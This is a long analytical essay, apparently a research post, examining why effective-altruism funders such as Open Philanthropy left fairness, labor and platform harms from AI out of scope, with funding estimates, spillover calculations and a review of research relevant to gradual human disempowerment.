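In late 2020, Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* explained Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that affect how AI turns out. The program funded work that might improve the results of transformative AI, especially by reducing the risk of catastrophe. Muehlhauser defines transformative AI by the size of its effects, so fairly simple software could count if two countries let it run part of their nuclear command and it started a war. Software that rejects qualified job applicants wouldn't count, however many people it harmed in this ordinary way.

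Muehlhauser's other reason was what he called "sign uncertainty," doubt about whether reaching a goal would be good or bad. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might make AI safer, but it might also give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. His example of ordinary uncertainty is a $1 million grant with a 60 percent chance of doing nothing and a 40 percent chance of doing 100 units of good. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If the 40 percent instead consists of a 25 percent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 15 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to 10 units, at $100,000 each. Open Philanthropy often gave up on a goal because of sign uncertainty.

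He also noted that relatively few people in AI governance shared Open Philanthropy's focus on transformative AI, which again counted in favor of its choice. He found the shortage understandable because the issues were speculative and beyond most people's planning horizon. He didn't claim that too many people were working on everything else. He was also willing to fund work on more immediate problems if it had a decent chance of helping later, even if the people doing it had no interest in transformative AI.

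By October 2024 Open Philanthropy had turned this scope into a rule for applicants. Its *Request for proposals* for AI governance ruled out work "that doesn't have likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI." Open Philanthropy acknowledged that many other projects might improve the results of society's wider use of AI, but it wasn't looking for them. A project's subject alone didn't disqualify it, so a lawyer could propose work on antitrust law if it was relevant to catastrophic risks from AI.

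Someone could probably have applied with a project on structural disempowerment. Open Philanthropy's examples of extreme risks included the permanent disempowerment of humanity by misaligned AI systems, and a burst of technological progress that disrupts institutions in ways that may be irreversible. Neither describes a slow loss of influence through AI that does what its owners want, but the list was explicitly incomplete. An applicant would have had to argue that the danger was big enough, though the rules did not require her to show that few people were working on it.

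### Which reason did the work

One way to compare the explanations is to ask whether the decision would have changed if the field had been more neglected but otherwise the same. If only ten people in the world had studied bias in hiring software in 2024, Open Philanthropy's rule would still have excluded an eleventh unless she could connect her work to a global catastrophe.

Grants in a crowded field support the same conclusion. Economics has plenty of researchers, yet Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University AI Economic Impacts Workshop* records a recommended grant of $120,000 for a meeting on the economic and social effects of transformative AI. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Virginia* (2025) records $109,564 for Anton Korinek's research on the economics of transformative AI. These grants may still have gone to a neglected subject, since few economists may study transformative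 AI. But the funders would then have defined that subject by scope before anyone could count its researchers.

A scope rule like this differs from the ITN framework, in which neglectedness or solvability can make up for a smaller scale. The rule excludes a problem that is too small before anyone considers the other two factors. Open Philanthropy may have had good reasons for a threshold, such as sparing its staff from scoring thousands of proposals on every kind of AI harm. But a critic who attacks the neglectedness score is then criticizing a calculation that Open Philanthropy never made for these proposals.

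Neglectedness did affect the initial choice of subject, since Open Philanthropy went into AI risk partly because few others had. If catastrophic risk from AI had been a crowded field in 2015, the funder might have put its money elsewhere, but that could have meant pandemics rather than hiring bias.

There is good evidence that doubt about whether action would help played a part. As early as 2015, staff thought it premature to advocate regulation because they understood the risks and policy options poorly. They also guessed that technical research was less likely than law, ethics or social science to lead to regulation, which could have tilted them away from the scholars who study fairness and platforms. But on its own, this doubt explains little about why present-day harms were left out. A law that lets rejected applicants demand a review has a fairly clear effect on those applicants. Its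 effect on an AI catastrophe decades later is very unclear, but that counts against the law only if a funder has already decided to judge it that way.

A shortage of staff and skills probably had a small effect. Both scientific advisers who recommended research directions in 2015 worked in machine learning, and they recommended technical work. By October 2024 Open Philanthropy had so many applications for its governance program that it turned away some it would previously have pursued. However, Dewey admitted in 2017 that Open Philanthropy didn't know where to find people with the skills to study how governments and companies would react to advanced AI. It funded the subject anyway, so a lack of experts evidently didn't stop it when it thought the stakes were high enough.

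Effective altruists may also have been reluctant to enter partisan politics, because American parties disagree about labor law and the regulation of technology companies. Neither Karnofsky in 2016 nor Muehlhauser, in explaining his scope, gave this as a reason. Muehlhauser's model of successful philanthropy was a 1991 law on securing Soviet nuclear weapons, which a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced together, but he chose it for its effect on catastrophic risk. This explanation remains a guess, though people who worked at Open Philanthropy might know whether party politics came up in private.

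Scale therefore best explains the exclusion, because a threshold for it became part of the program's scope. This means the likely mistake about structural disempowerment concerned its scale rather than its neglectedness. The problem could have been in scope from 2016 on if someone had persuaded Open Philanthropy that a slow loss of influence might be permanent and as bad as an AI takeover. A correct count of the people studying it wouldn't have been enough, because a problem below the threshold was ineligible however few people worked on it.

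The claim that EA left these harms alone because others were already handling them comes mainly from the Forum, where people explained or defended a choice that funders had already made. Karnofsky's "somewhat less neglected" is the main exception. Crowding may have seemed too obvious to mention, but Open Philanthropy's staff readily cited neglectedness when it favored their own work, and their readers cared a great deal about it. If the staff had a count showing that the fairness, labor and platform fields were crowded, they had strong reason to publish it.

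## How crowded the fairness, labor and platform fields were

Open Philanthropy published no such count, so anyone checking the claim has to compile one from budgets, founding dates and grant announcements. These measures are rough, and the results differ across the three fields. In 2015 automation and platforms were established subjects. Organized research on algorithmic fairness was younger than research on AI safety, and may have been no bigger.

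### AI safety in 2015

The investigation that Karnofsky's staff published that year lists five organizations working on risks from AI and gives financial figures for two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on making very capable AI safe, raised $1,237,557 in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about £700,000 (roughly $1 million) in 2013. The other three were too new to have figures, and one of them, the Future of Life Institute, relied on volunteers.

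That makes about $2.2 million a year. The total mixes money raised with money budgeted, covers two different years, and includes the Future of Humanity Institute's work on dangers other than AI. Musk's one-time gift of $10 million was more than four times as much. If the grantees spent it over three years, it would have raised the total to about $5.6 million a year.

A count of money also misses people who would like to work on a problem but can't get paid for it. The 300 or so teams that applied for Musk's money asked for nearly $100 million in all. Some of them probably wanted to pay for research they would have done anyway. Even so, the field seems to have been shorter of money than of applicants. (It was short of expertise too. Karnofsky's staff noted that very little of the existing work came from people who knew machine learning well.)

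AI safety was a small field, but *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces it back to 2000. That year, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI, under another name, to speed up the development of advanced AI. MIRI turned to the dangers of advanced AI in 2005, the same year that Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute.

### Fairness was younger

People had studied biased software long before 2015. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a well-known paper on bias in computer systems in 1996, and lawyers had argued about discrimination in hiring and lending for decades. But fairness researchers had hardly any meetings of their own or institutes to employ them. They held their first workshop on fairness in machine learning in December 2014, as a side event at a larger conference. It grew into the conference now called FAccT, which first met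 on its own in February 2018.

The research institute Data & Society opened in 2014 and the AI Now Institute in 2017. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in 2021. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and it brought many researchers into the field. So organized fairness research was about two years old when Open Philanthropy chose its subject.

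Founding dates measure a field's age better than its size, since a two-year-old field can have hundreds of people in it. How crowded a field looks also depends on which related work is counted. Campos and Schiff describe AI ethics as a movement that drew on older work in engineering ethics, computing ethics and robot ethics, and was motivated by concerns about autonomous weapons, lost jobs and biased algorithms. Someone counting all of that work in 2015 would have found plenty of people, but only a few trying to detect or prevent bias in learning systems.

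It was people on the Forum, not Karnofsky, who thought bias already got plenty of attention, and they had a better case the later they said it. Campos and Schiff think AI ethics has had unusual success in getting attention from policymakers for such a new subject. Most government documents on AI strategy now have large sections on ethics, and companies and agencies have created jobs for specialists in it. (A section in a strategy document costs very little, so this is better evidence of attention than of effort.)

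A donor in 2015 who cared only about neglectedness would therefore have had about as good a reason to investigate fairness as AI safety. If returns in new fields grow with the square root of the resources invested, as Cotton-Barratt thought they might, the first grants to fairness would not have been especially valuable just because the field was young. But the field's youth would have made a rough headcount a poor reason to dismiss those grants.

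### Automation and platforms were older subjects

Economists were already worrying about machines taking jobs when John Maynard Keynes wrote about "technological unemployment" in 1930. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of computerization, and other economists spent years disputing the figure. Government agencies also measured employment and wages every month, a large expense that no foundation had to bear. Karnofsky's mild judgement about automation therefore looks correct.

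The claim that labor research was crowded looks less secure for one part of the subject. Much of the older research is about which tasks machines will take over and where the displaced workers will go next, on the assumption that there will be other jobs for them. Far fewer economists had studied an economy in which AI could do nearly all work. The Future of Life Institute was asking for work in this less-studied area when it called for research on a flourishing low-employment society in 2015.

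The economics of platforms also had a solid literature. In 2003, Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole published an influential model of markets that connect two groups of customers, and Tirole won the 2014 Nobel prize in economics for his work on market power and regulation. In April 2015, the European Commission formally accused Google of favoring its own shopping service in search results, a practice close to how the invented marketplace treats its sellers.

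80,000 Hours' definition of neglectedness counts anyone who intends to solve the problem, so a competition authority with hundreds of lawyers makes the platform field look very crowded. The same field might have been nearly empty under Coefficient Giving's definition, which counts only philanthropic money. The two definitions could also give different results for fairness or automation, but the gap would probably be smaller, since no public body was suing over those harms on the same scale.

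### New money for automation

Automation has attracted most of the new money since 2025. In May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed an initial $250 million to economic research and aid. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* (Siddarth and Zaremba) lists three areas for the money: measuring what AI does to the economy, helping workers and communities through the disruption, and testing new ways to share the gains, such as public wealth funds. Some of it will pay for the foundation's own work rather than for outside research.

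Two months later Anthropic announced a $200 million fund for outside research. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) describes large trials of retraining, income support, guaranteed jobs, and accounts that would give workers a share in AI-driven growth. Most projects will get $5–30 million, which implies about 7 to 40 projects. The fund won't directly support projects under $1 million, because the company found many small grants hard to manage. Michael Webb's $76,318 project on taxing an automated economy, one of the two labor grants of 2015, would have been far below that minimum.

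Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, runs a program called *AI at Work*. It offers early-career researchers up to $200,000 each to measure what AI tools do in real workplaces, and lists 18 awards for 2025. Only a handful have titles clearly about people who have lost work or are looking for it. Others cover retail pharmacies in Kenya and public procurement in Chile. For 2026, the program made displaced workers one of its two priorities.

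Schmidt Sciences also thinks there are "too few" good field experiments on AI in the workplace. A field can have thousands of economists and still lack the study a government needs. This supports critics who object to inferring from a large number of researchers that few opportunities remain, though a funder has a reason to describe its own subject as under-researched.

Coefficient Giving also invited proposals for $10–30 million in grants in *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, which Mousa (2026) posted on the Forum on June 19. It admitted that the "vast majority" of its work on health, science and economic growth doesn't focus on the possibility of transformative AI, and it called the new grants a step toward closing that gap.

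The suggested projects include a quarterly survey of jobs in outsourcing, research on how poorer countries could collect taxes as wages shrink, and help for regulators who oversee gig platforms and automated hiring. The last of these would address harms much like those that EA funders used to leave alone.

The call also loosens the scope rule that kept those harms out, since applicants no longer have to connect their work to a possible catastrophe. Coefficient Giving wants work on outcomes that are abrupt but not catastrophic, and leaves catastrophes to a separate fund. Applicants still have to connect their work to a world that AI has drastically changed, so the case of the woman whom the hiring program rejected is probably still out of scope.

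For these grants, work counts as neglected if it would happen more slowly, less well or not at all without Coefficient Giving's money. A reviewer can judge that without counting everyone in the field. This works better than a count in a crowded subject, because the reviewer can identify a study that is missing even when thousands of others exist. Staff also describe work on low- and middle-income countries as relatively neglected, a difference that a single score for automation would have hidden.

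### New money for fairness and platforms

Fairness research gets some of its new money from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) dates the coalition's pledge to October 14, 2025. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas for the money: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. Biased decisions don't have their own area, but automated decisions about credit and lending come up under security, along with driverless cars.

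The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, the first announcement of grants from the coalition's shared fund, covers $8 million already awarded and another $10 million set aside for a later competition. Ten organizations, including AI Now and Gebru's institute, got $500,000 each. The other $3 million of the awarded money went to a project led by Data & Society on how communities can have a say in AI.

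On a generous reading, perhaps half of those ten work mainly on civil rights, workers or harm from automated systems. The others include journalists, a group that helps colleges adopt AI, and an arts organization. None has platform competition as the stated purpose of its grant.

Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10 million competition on September 10 for community-led projects in education, labor and the economy, or the humanities, arts and culture. The competition left out democracy and security, so a group that wanted to challenge biased lending would have had to present its work as a project in one of the eligible areas.

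Online platforms get the least attention, and none of the five programs makes their market power a priority. Governments have remained the main actors. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon, accusing it among other things of charging sellers excessive fees and pushing its own products up the search results. One philanthropist might conclude that the field is crowded, while another might notice that sellers have few advocates outside government and that a new administration can drop a lawsuit.

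| Program | Promised | Awards at the time of the announcements | Does the funder sell AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | $8 million from the shared fund, plus members' own grants | Mostly not |
| OpenAI Foundation, economic futures | $250 million to start with | None yet | Yes, through the company it controls |
| Anthropic, Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | None yet | Yes |
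| Coefficient Giving, health and wellbeing call | $10–30 million | None yet | No |
| Schmidt Sciences, AI at Work | Up to $200,000 a researcher | 18 in 2025 | No |

### Promises and payments

The promised column comes to nearly $1 billion, but that total is almost meaningless. It adds a five-year pledge to funds with no closing date, and the coalition's $500 million combines a shared fund with grants that members make from their own budgets, such as the $10 million in the MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. The foundations call these new investments, but outsiders can't easily tell how many the members would have made anyway.

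OpenAI's nonprofit has promised far more money than it granted in 2024 and 2025. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that it granted $7.6 million in 2024. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion without a time frame, and in March 2026 it promised $1 billion within a year. Its 2025 grants came to about $41 million, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That is about $1 for every $4,000 it held in OpenAI shares and rights to shares.

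Payments have sped up since. In December, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. Much of this may be unrelated to jobs, since health is one of the foundation's main subjects. The billion may also include the $250 million for economic futures, so adding the two could count some money twice.

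Even grants that have certainly been paid can be counted in the wrong category. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 nonprofits that share $50 million for community services, arts and local journalism. Nearly all of the foundation's 2025 grants were of the same kind, and Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts that year's community grants at $40.5 million. A grant to a theater that tries out a chatbot doesn't make the study of unemployment more crowded, though a quick count might include all of this money as spending on AI's social effects.

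### Funders with a stake in the answer

The two largest commitments to research on automation come from organizations whose products may cause it. NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption* notes that the foundation received 26 percent of OpenAI's business in a restructuring. Anthropic wants to study who would bear the cost of taxes on AI, including a tax on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure usage. Any researchers it funds who recommended a high token tax would be recommending a tax on Anthropic.

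This doesn't make the research bad. Anthropic itself put the tax question on the list, and Siddarth and Zaremba want to study taxes on windfall profits and capital income, which could cost OpenAI a lot of money. An AI company also has data on how people use its products that a university may not. The greater danger is probably that some questions never get proposed. An economist who thinks a company should sell its systems more slowly, or not sell some of them at all, might reasonably guess that these are the wrong funds to ask.

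Money from AI companies may therefore crowd some questions much more than others. Trials of retraining could soon have more money than good researchers can spend, while studies of whether to slow deployment remain neglected. An independent donor who looked only at the $450 million from the two organizations might leave the whole subject to them, including the questions they are least likely to fund.

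Platform research has an older and weaker version of the same problem. The fortune behind Coefficient Giving came from Facebook, and the one behind Omidyar Network came from eBay, an online marketplace.

### People are harder to count

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a joint statement about AI and the economy. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that the signatories included 16 Nobel laureates, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The signatories wrote that AI might become radically more powerful within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time.

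That is very close to Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI, an idea few economists took seriously in 2016. Joseph Stiglitz, who wrote about AI and workers' property rights in 2018, signed it. So did Daron Acemoglu, who had long doubted forecasts of large productivity gains from AI. He told Guggenheim that the speed of recent progress had surprised him. He still thought it unrealistic that AI would do half of all entry-level jobs within a couple of years, but he thought it would likely do 10 percent of jobs within ten years and said the disruption would be huge.

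Signing a statement takes only a few minutes, so the 200 signatories can't be counted as people working on the issue. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed, thought the text was too weak because it named no principle for governments to follow. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control. If all the signatories switched to studying an economy transformed by AI, their field would be a fifth that size, with far more famous people in it.

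### Which side is more crowded now?

Funding for AI safety has grown enormously since 2015. Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate philanthropy implies that donors gave between $450 million and $750 million to AI safety and security in 2024. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at $1 billion, perhaps because it includes money from companies and governments. The midpoint of the philanthropic range, $600 million, is about 270 times what MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute together had before Musk's gift, or about 110 times the total if his gift is spread over three years. On 80,000 Hours' scale, AI safety has therefore lost between 4 and 5 points for neglectedness, which is enough to change a ranking.

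A rough estimate of the new money for AI and jobs is about $130 million a year, less than a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. It rests on these guesses: the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic spend their funds over five years, Humanity AI gives a fifth of its pledge to labor, Coefficient Giving spends the full $30 million over two years, and Schmidt Sciences makes 18 awards a year at the maximum amount. If the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic spent everything in two years, the total would be about $265 million a year, still less than half of the money for AI safety.

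This leaves out every other foundation's grants, so philanthropy for AI and jobs must be larger than $130 million. It also leaves out university salaries and government statistics, which probably cost far more than all the grants together. So whether the labor field is more crowded than AI safety may depend on whose money one counts. Under the earlier formula, when the field working on the present-day harm had ten times the resources of AI safety and was ten times easier to make progress in, the catastrophic risk was the better choice if it did more expected damage than the present-day harm. With the philanthropic figures above and the same guess about progress, it would have to do about 46 times as much.

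Someone who thinks AI might kill everybody will easily accept a factor of 46. But AI safety no longer has the advantage that neglectedness gave it in the original argument, at least for a funder that counts only philanthropic money, and the case for it then depends on the stakes. For fairness and platforms, the comparison would probably be even more lopsided, because the new programs promise them much less.

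The gap could soon widen. Guggenheim reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told an audience in July to expect "world historical increases" in giving by people concerned with AI. If donations to AI safety grew tenfold and the money for AI and jobs stayed the same, the factor of 46 would become 460, though some of the new donors may prefer to fund work on jobs.

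## Does work on present-day harms also reduce structural disempowerment?

Suppose two people set out to help the disabled man whose benefits a program wrongly stopped. A statistician finds out why the program makes more mistakes about people like him and corrects the program. A lawyer wins a rule that an official must review every decision to stop someone's benefits and may overturn it. Both reduce a present-day harm, but only the lawyer's rule keeps a person in the system who could refuse to carry out a cruel policy. That would matter a great deal if people were losing influence over the state. A count of the money spent on algorithmic harms would treat both projects alike.

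Spillover is the share of work on one problem that also helps with another. If most work on bias, jobs and platforms has effects like the lawyer's, the fields to which funders left structural disempowerment are addressing it fairly well. But if most of it is like the statistician's, thousands of people could be working on present-day harms while hardly anyone slows the loss of influence.

### Where a field begins and ends

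Counting the resources that go to a problem requires deciding what belongs to it. The Forum essay *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* proposes that funders count the money behind each solution instead of the whole problem. In its example, hundreds of millions of dollars a year go to preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction goes to helping people survive the aftermath, for instance by finding foods that don't need sunlight. A funder who scores nuclear war as a single problem may decide that it is fairly crowded and never consider the food research.

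The replies to the essay show how hard it is to judge how crowded the narrower field is. The essay also names rainforest protection as a neglected part of climate work, but one commenter called this "very wrong empirically," because natural solutions are among the best-funded parts of climate philanthropy. Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, was interviewing at a startup that makes sensors from an unusual kind of molecule. The startup has almost no competitors among companies that use the molecule, but a great many among companies that sell laboratory tests. He suspected that a gap inside a busy field is more likely than other gaps to exist for a good reason.

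A third commenter pointed out that a cause is only a cluster of solutions. One can narrow international development to global health, then malaria, then bed nets, then bed nets in a particular village, and stop wherever is useful. Funders tend to stop where their staff can specialize. That is a sensible way to organize an office, but it doesn't ensure that all the work within a cause helps with the same thing.

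### The same money at four rates of spillover

Suppose a broad field called "the social effects of AI" has $500 million a year (all the figures here are invented). Of that, $5 million goes directly to structural disempowerment and $495 million to biased decisions, lost jobs and online platforms. Let s be the spillover, so that a dollar spent on the present-day harms does as much against disempowerment as s dollars of direct work. In millions of dollars, the resources that effectively go to disempowerment are then:

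5 + 495 × s

Under the logarithmic rule, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the scale of the problem divided by the resources already devoted to it. The third column below compares the value of the next dollar of direct work on disempowerment with the value a funder would expect after counting all $500 million, assuming the same scale in both calculations.

| Spillover (s) | Effective resources | Value of the next dollar, compared with the lumped count | Difference on 80,000 Hours' scale | Share of the stakes at which the advantage disappears |
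|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 million | 100 times | 4 points | 1% |
| 0.01 | $10 million | 50 times | 3.4 points | 2% |
| 0.1 | $54.5 million | 9 times | 1.9 points | 11% |
| 1 | $500 million | The same | None | 100% |

With no spillover, lumping the fields together hides a hundredfold difference, which is enough by itself to reach 80,000 Hours' 4-point threshold for ranking one problem above another. Even 1 percent spillover halves the difference, because 1 percent of the large field is about as much as the whole of the tiny one. Left-handed claims clerks illustrate the bottom row, since anything that helps unemployed clerks in general helps them just as much.

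But the third column overstates the advantage of disempowerment work, because it counts all the harm that the big field was trying to prevent as part of the small field's stakes. Dividing the money between the fields requires dividing the stakes the same way. If disempowerment accounts for a tenth of the total stakes and s is 0.1, the ninefold advantage falls to 0.9, a slight disadvantage. The last column gives the break-even share of the stakes for each rate of spillover.

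Spillover also makes work on present-day harms more valuable. Suppose the total stakes are 1,000 units, with 100 from disempowerment and 900 from present-day harms, and s is again 0.1. Under the logarithmic rule, the next million dollars of direct work on disempowerment scores 100 ÷ 54.5, or about 1.8. A million for present-day harms scores 900 ÷ 495, also about 1.8, plus a tenth of the direct work's score, for a total of about 2.0. If disempowerment accounted for half the stakes instead, direct work would score 9.2 and work on present-day harms 1.9. A funder therefore can't compare the two from a headcount alone, and has to estimate both s and disempowerment's share of the stakes.

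80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, so it would base disempowerment's neglectedness score on the $5 million, which makes the problem look very neglected. But with s at 0.1, doubling that money raises the effective resources only from $54.5 million to $59.5 million, or 9 percent. Solvability should therefore get a much lower score, which offsets nearly all of the gain in neglectedness. Either way of counting gives roughly the same answer if the funder uses it for both factors. It would be a mistake to combine the high neglectedness score from one method with the high solvability score from the other.

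### One researcher's scores

Nobody seems to have measured s. The closest thing to an estimate comes from Andrew Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He is the AI safety researcher whose later estimate of the chance of extinction Kulveit and colleagues quote. In the 2020 post he scored ten areas of AI research on how much they help to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad, on what they teach people who think about such risks, and on how neglected they are. He calls the scores "entirely subjective." These are six of the ten:

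| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 6/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 3/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 6/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 8/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
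| Preference learning | 1/10 | 4/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |

Computational social choice studies algorithms for making group decisions, such as voting systems. Accountability researchers try to make it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their AI systems do. Interpretability makes the reasoning of AI systems easier for people to follow. Agent foundations is the kind of mathematical theory MIRI works on. Preference learning teaches AI systems what people want.

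Critch scores fairness six times as high as preference learning, which most people in EA would have counted as core safety research. He thinks that better alignment brings powerful systems to market sooner and leaves less time to negotiate treaties about them. He also expects the worst risks to come from interactions among many people and many AI systems, and he doesn't think that making each system obey its owner would prevent them. Kulveit and colleagues reason similarly, so his scores are more relevant to structural disempowerment than most ratings of existential risk would be.

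Critch gives four reasons for hope about fairness research. It gets computer scientists to think about values that serve a whole society, and it makes them notice the society around their inventions. It may also make them more sensitive to unfair uses of power, such as putting all of humanity at risk without asking. Finally, it helps regulators, who find it hard to demand something of a company that can say nobody knows how to do it. That excuse is weaker when researchers have already published a technique than when one is ten years away. Fairness research has supplied techniques that regulators can point to, and Critch thinks this makes it easier to govern AI in general.

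The case for accountability research starts by comparing technology companies with drug companies. A company that wants to create a synthetic virus needs permission, must follow safety procedures and must let outsiders check that it does. When he wrote, a technology company could develop almost any algorithm in private. He thought researchers who grew uncomfortable with AI systems that nobody could inspect might come to feel the same about the companies. He valued the European Union's 2018 data protection law for a similar reason, because even though it was imperfect, it gave the public a bargaining position that later laws could improve.

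He argues for social choice by forecasting that companies will learn to build AI that does what each customer wants and sell it widely. The world economy will then become too fast and complicated for people to monitor, so they will need algorithms to keep other algorithms answerable to human welfare, and somebody will have to work out beforehand how the monitoring algorithms should weigh different people's interests. He thinks it would be a terrible idea to leave that question to future AI systems, because people who hadn't studied it couldn't tell whether the answers were any good.

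Fairness research could plausibly help in these ways, but a score of 6 out of 10 doesn't mean that s is 0.6. The scores don't compare an hour of fairness research with an hour of direct work on disempowerment, which isn't one of the ten areas. Critch also warns that most fairness research has not been done with existential safety in mind. He thought that by 2020 fairness as a whole was not particularly neglected, but that fairness research in the service of "societal-scale safety" was quite neglected, which is the boundary problem again. Even among the six fairness papers he lists as especially valuable, most are about how to define fair decisions or what happens when software enforces them, and one is about what public officials need from such software.

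His scores for 2015 agree with the founding dates of the fairness institutions. He rates fairness at 7 for neglect in 2015, only slightly below interpretability, and at 3 in 2020.

### What economists study when they study transformative AI

If economists were working on lost political leverage, their work would probably appear in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026), which collects sixteen studies from a Stanford conference in September 2025. The organizers asked contributors to assume that AI equal to millions of brilliant people already existed, and to work out what would follow in their own specialties.

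In their introduction, the editors, Agrawal and colleagues, summarize every chapter, and most seem to be about growth, markets, wages, taxes or the flow of information. Restrepo calculates that labor's share of income would approach zero in the long run, even if people kept some role in the economy. Manning and Aguirre find that 7.2 million American workers are highly exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt. Most of them have clerical and administrative jobs, like the insurer's claims clerks. None of the summaries describes a chapter on whether a government would still answer to citizens whose work it no longer needed.

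The chapter by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig comes closest. Economists have long argued that markets work better than central planning because useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and no planner can collect it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI might collect it, making central decisions more efficient and concentrating power. The people who hold this knowledge would then lose influence in a different way from the insurer's clerks, because nobody would need to consult them once the software had their knowledge.

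Some of the other chapters could help with disempowerment indirectly. Restrepo's result is an important premise of the argument about leverage, since people can hardly bargain with their labor if it earns almost nothing. But a proposal that helps with lost income can also make the loss of leverage worse. Korinek and Lockwood study how governments could keep raising money as wages disappear, first by taxing consumption instead of labor and later by taxing autonomous AI systems directly. The second stage might keep public services funded, but it would also raise the share of revenue that comes from AI, which Drago and Laine would watch as a sign that the state no longer depends on its citizens.

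*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) runs into the same difficulty while taking gradual disempowerment seriously. It predicts that governments will lose their incentive to look after people once most revenue comes from taxing AI, and concludes that they should pass a tax on AI use beforehand, while they still have the incentive. That could work if the law also gave citizens a claim on the money that later governments couldn't easily remove. Without such a claim, the tax might finance the very independence from citizens that the paper fears. (The paper also overstates the comparison with oil states. It says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.)

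So spillover can be negative. In the invented field, if s were minus 0.005, the $495 million would cancel the effect of about half of the $5 million spent directly on disempowerment.

Economists have begun to separate decision-making power from income distribution, as the misfiling argument does. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists them as separate items among nine "Grand Challenges" for the profession.

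### Workers who can still bargain

Research on technology at work discusses power more than the book does. *Digital Labor* (2025) reviews studies of online and AI-related work and finds that they repeatedly report power imbalances between workers and employers, low pay and opaque decisions. It describes Dynamo, a system that helps people who do small online tasks organize and push for better treatment. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that software that manages each worker separately breaks up what used to be a collective bargaining position. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) recommends stronger bargaining rights, independent audits of algorithms and the use of competition law, but notes that political constraints hinder all three.

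A union that negotiates over software addresses workers' influence as well as their pay. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) treats such negotiations as a form of self-government, in which people govern the systems that control their work. If the insurer's forty clerks had won a contract requiring a person to approve every claim rejection, they would have protected their jobs and kept staff at the insurer who could refuse an order.

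However, this research mostly concerns workers whom companies still need. Delivery drivers can put pressure on an app by striking because it can't yet deliver food without them. The remedies may help them greatly now but lose their force once the company can replace them. So the spillover is probably much larger for work done while most people still have jobs, and it would last longest if unions used their present strength to win legal rights that don't depend on striking. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) identifies another limit: researchers have studied how software manages gig workers, but the management of office workers by AI, which threatens their jobs most directly, "remains largely understudied."

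Other work focuses on income even when its subject is power. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) is about large technology companies and human rights, but its review of the evidence on automation covers studies of industrial robots. These studies found that exposed parts of the United States lost jobs and wages, that total local employment in Germany did not fall by a comparable amount, and that employment in Japan rose. The results are useful to a labor ministry, but they don't show whether German workers could still threaten a strike as effectively as before.

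Lawyers have also noticed gradual disempowerment, though that doesn't mean they are working on it. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, considers the objection that its proposal would speed up disempowerment. It replies that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment will be political, because people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This reply has some merit, since pensioners' votes still count after they stop working, but it assumes the disputed point that votes will keep influencing a state that needs nothing else from its voters.

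### Two communities that seldom write together

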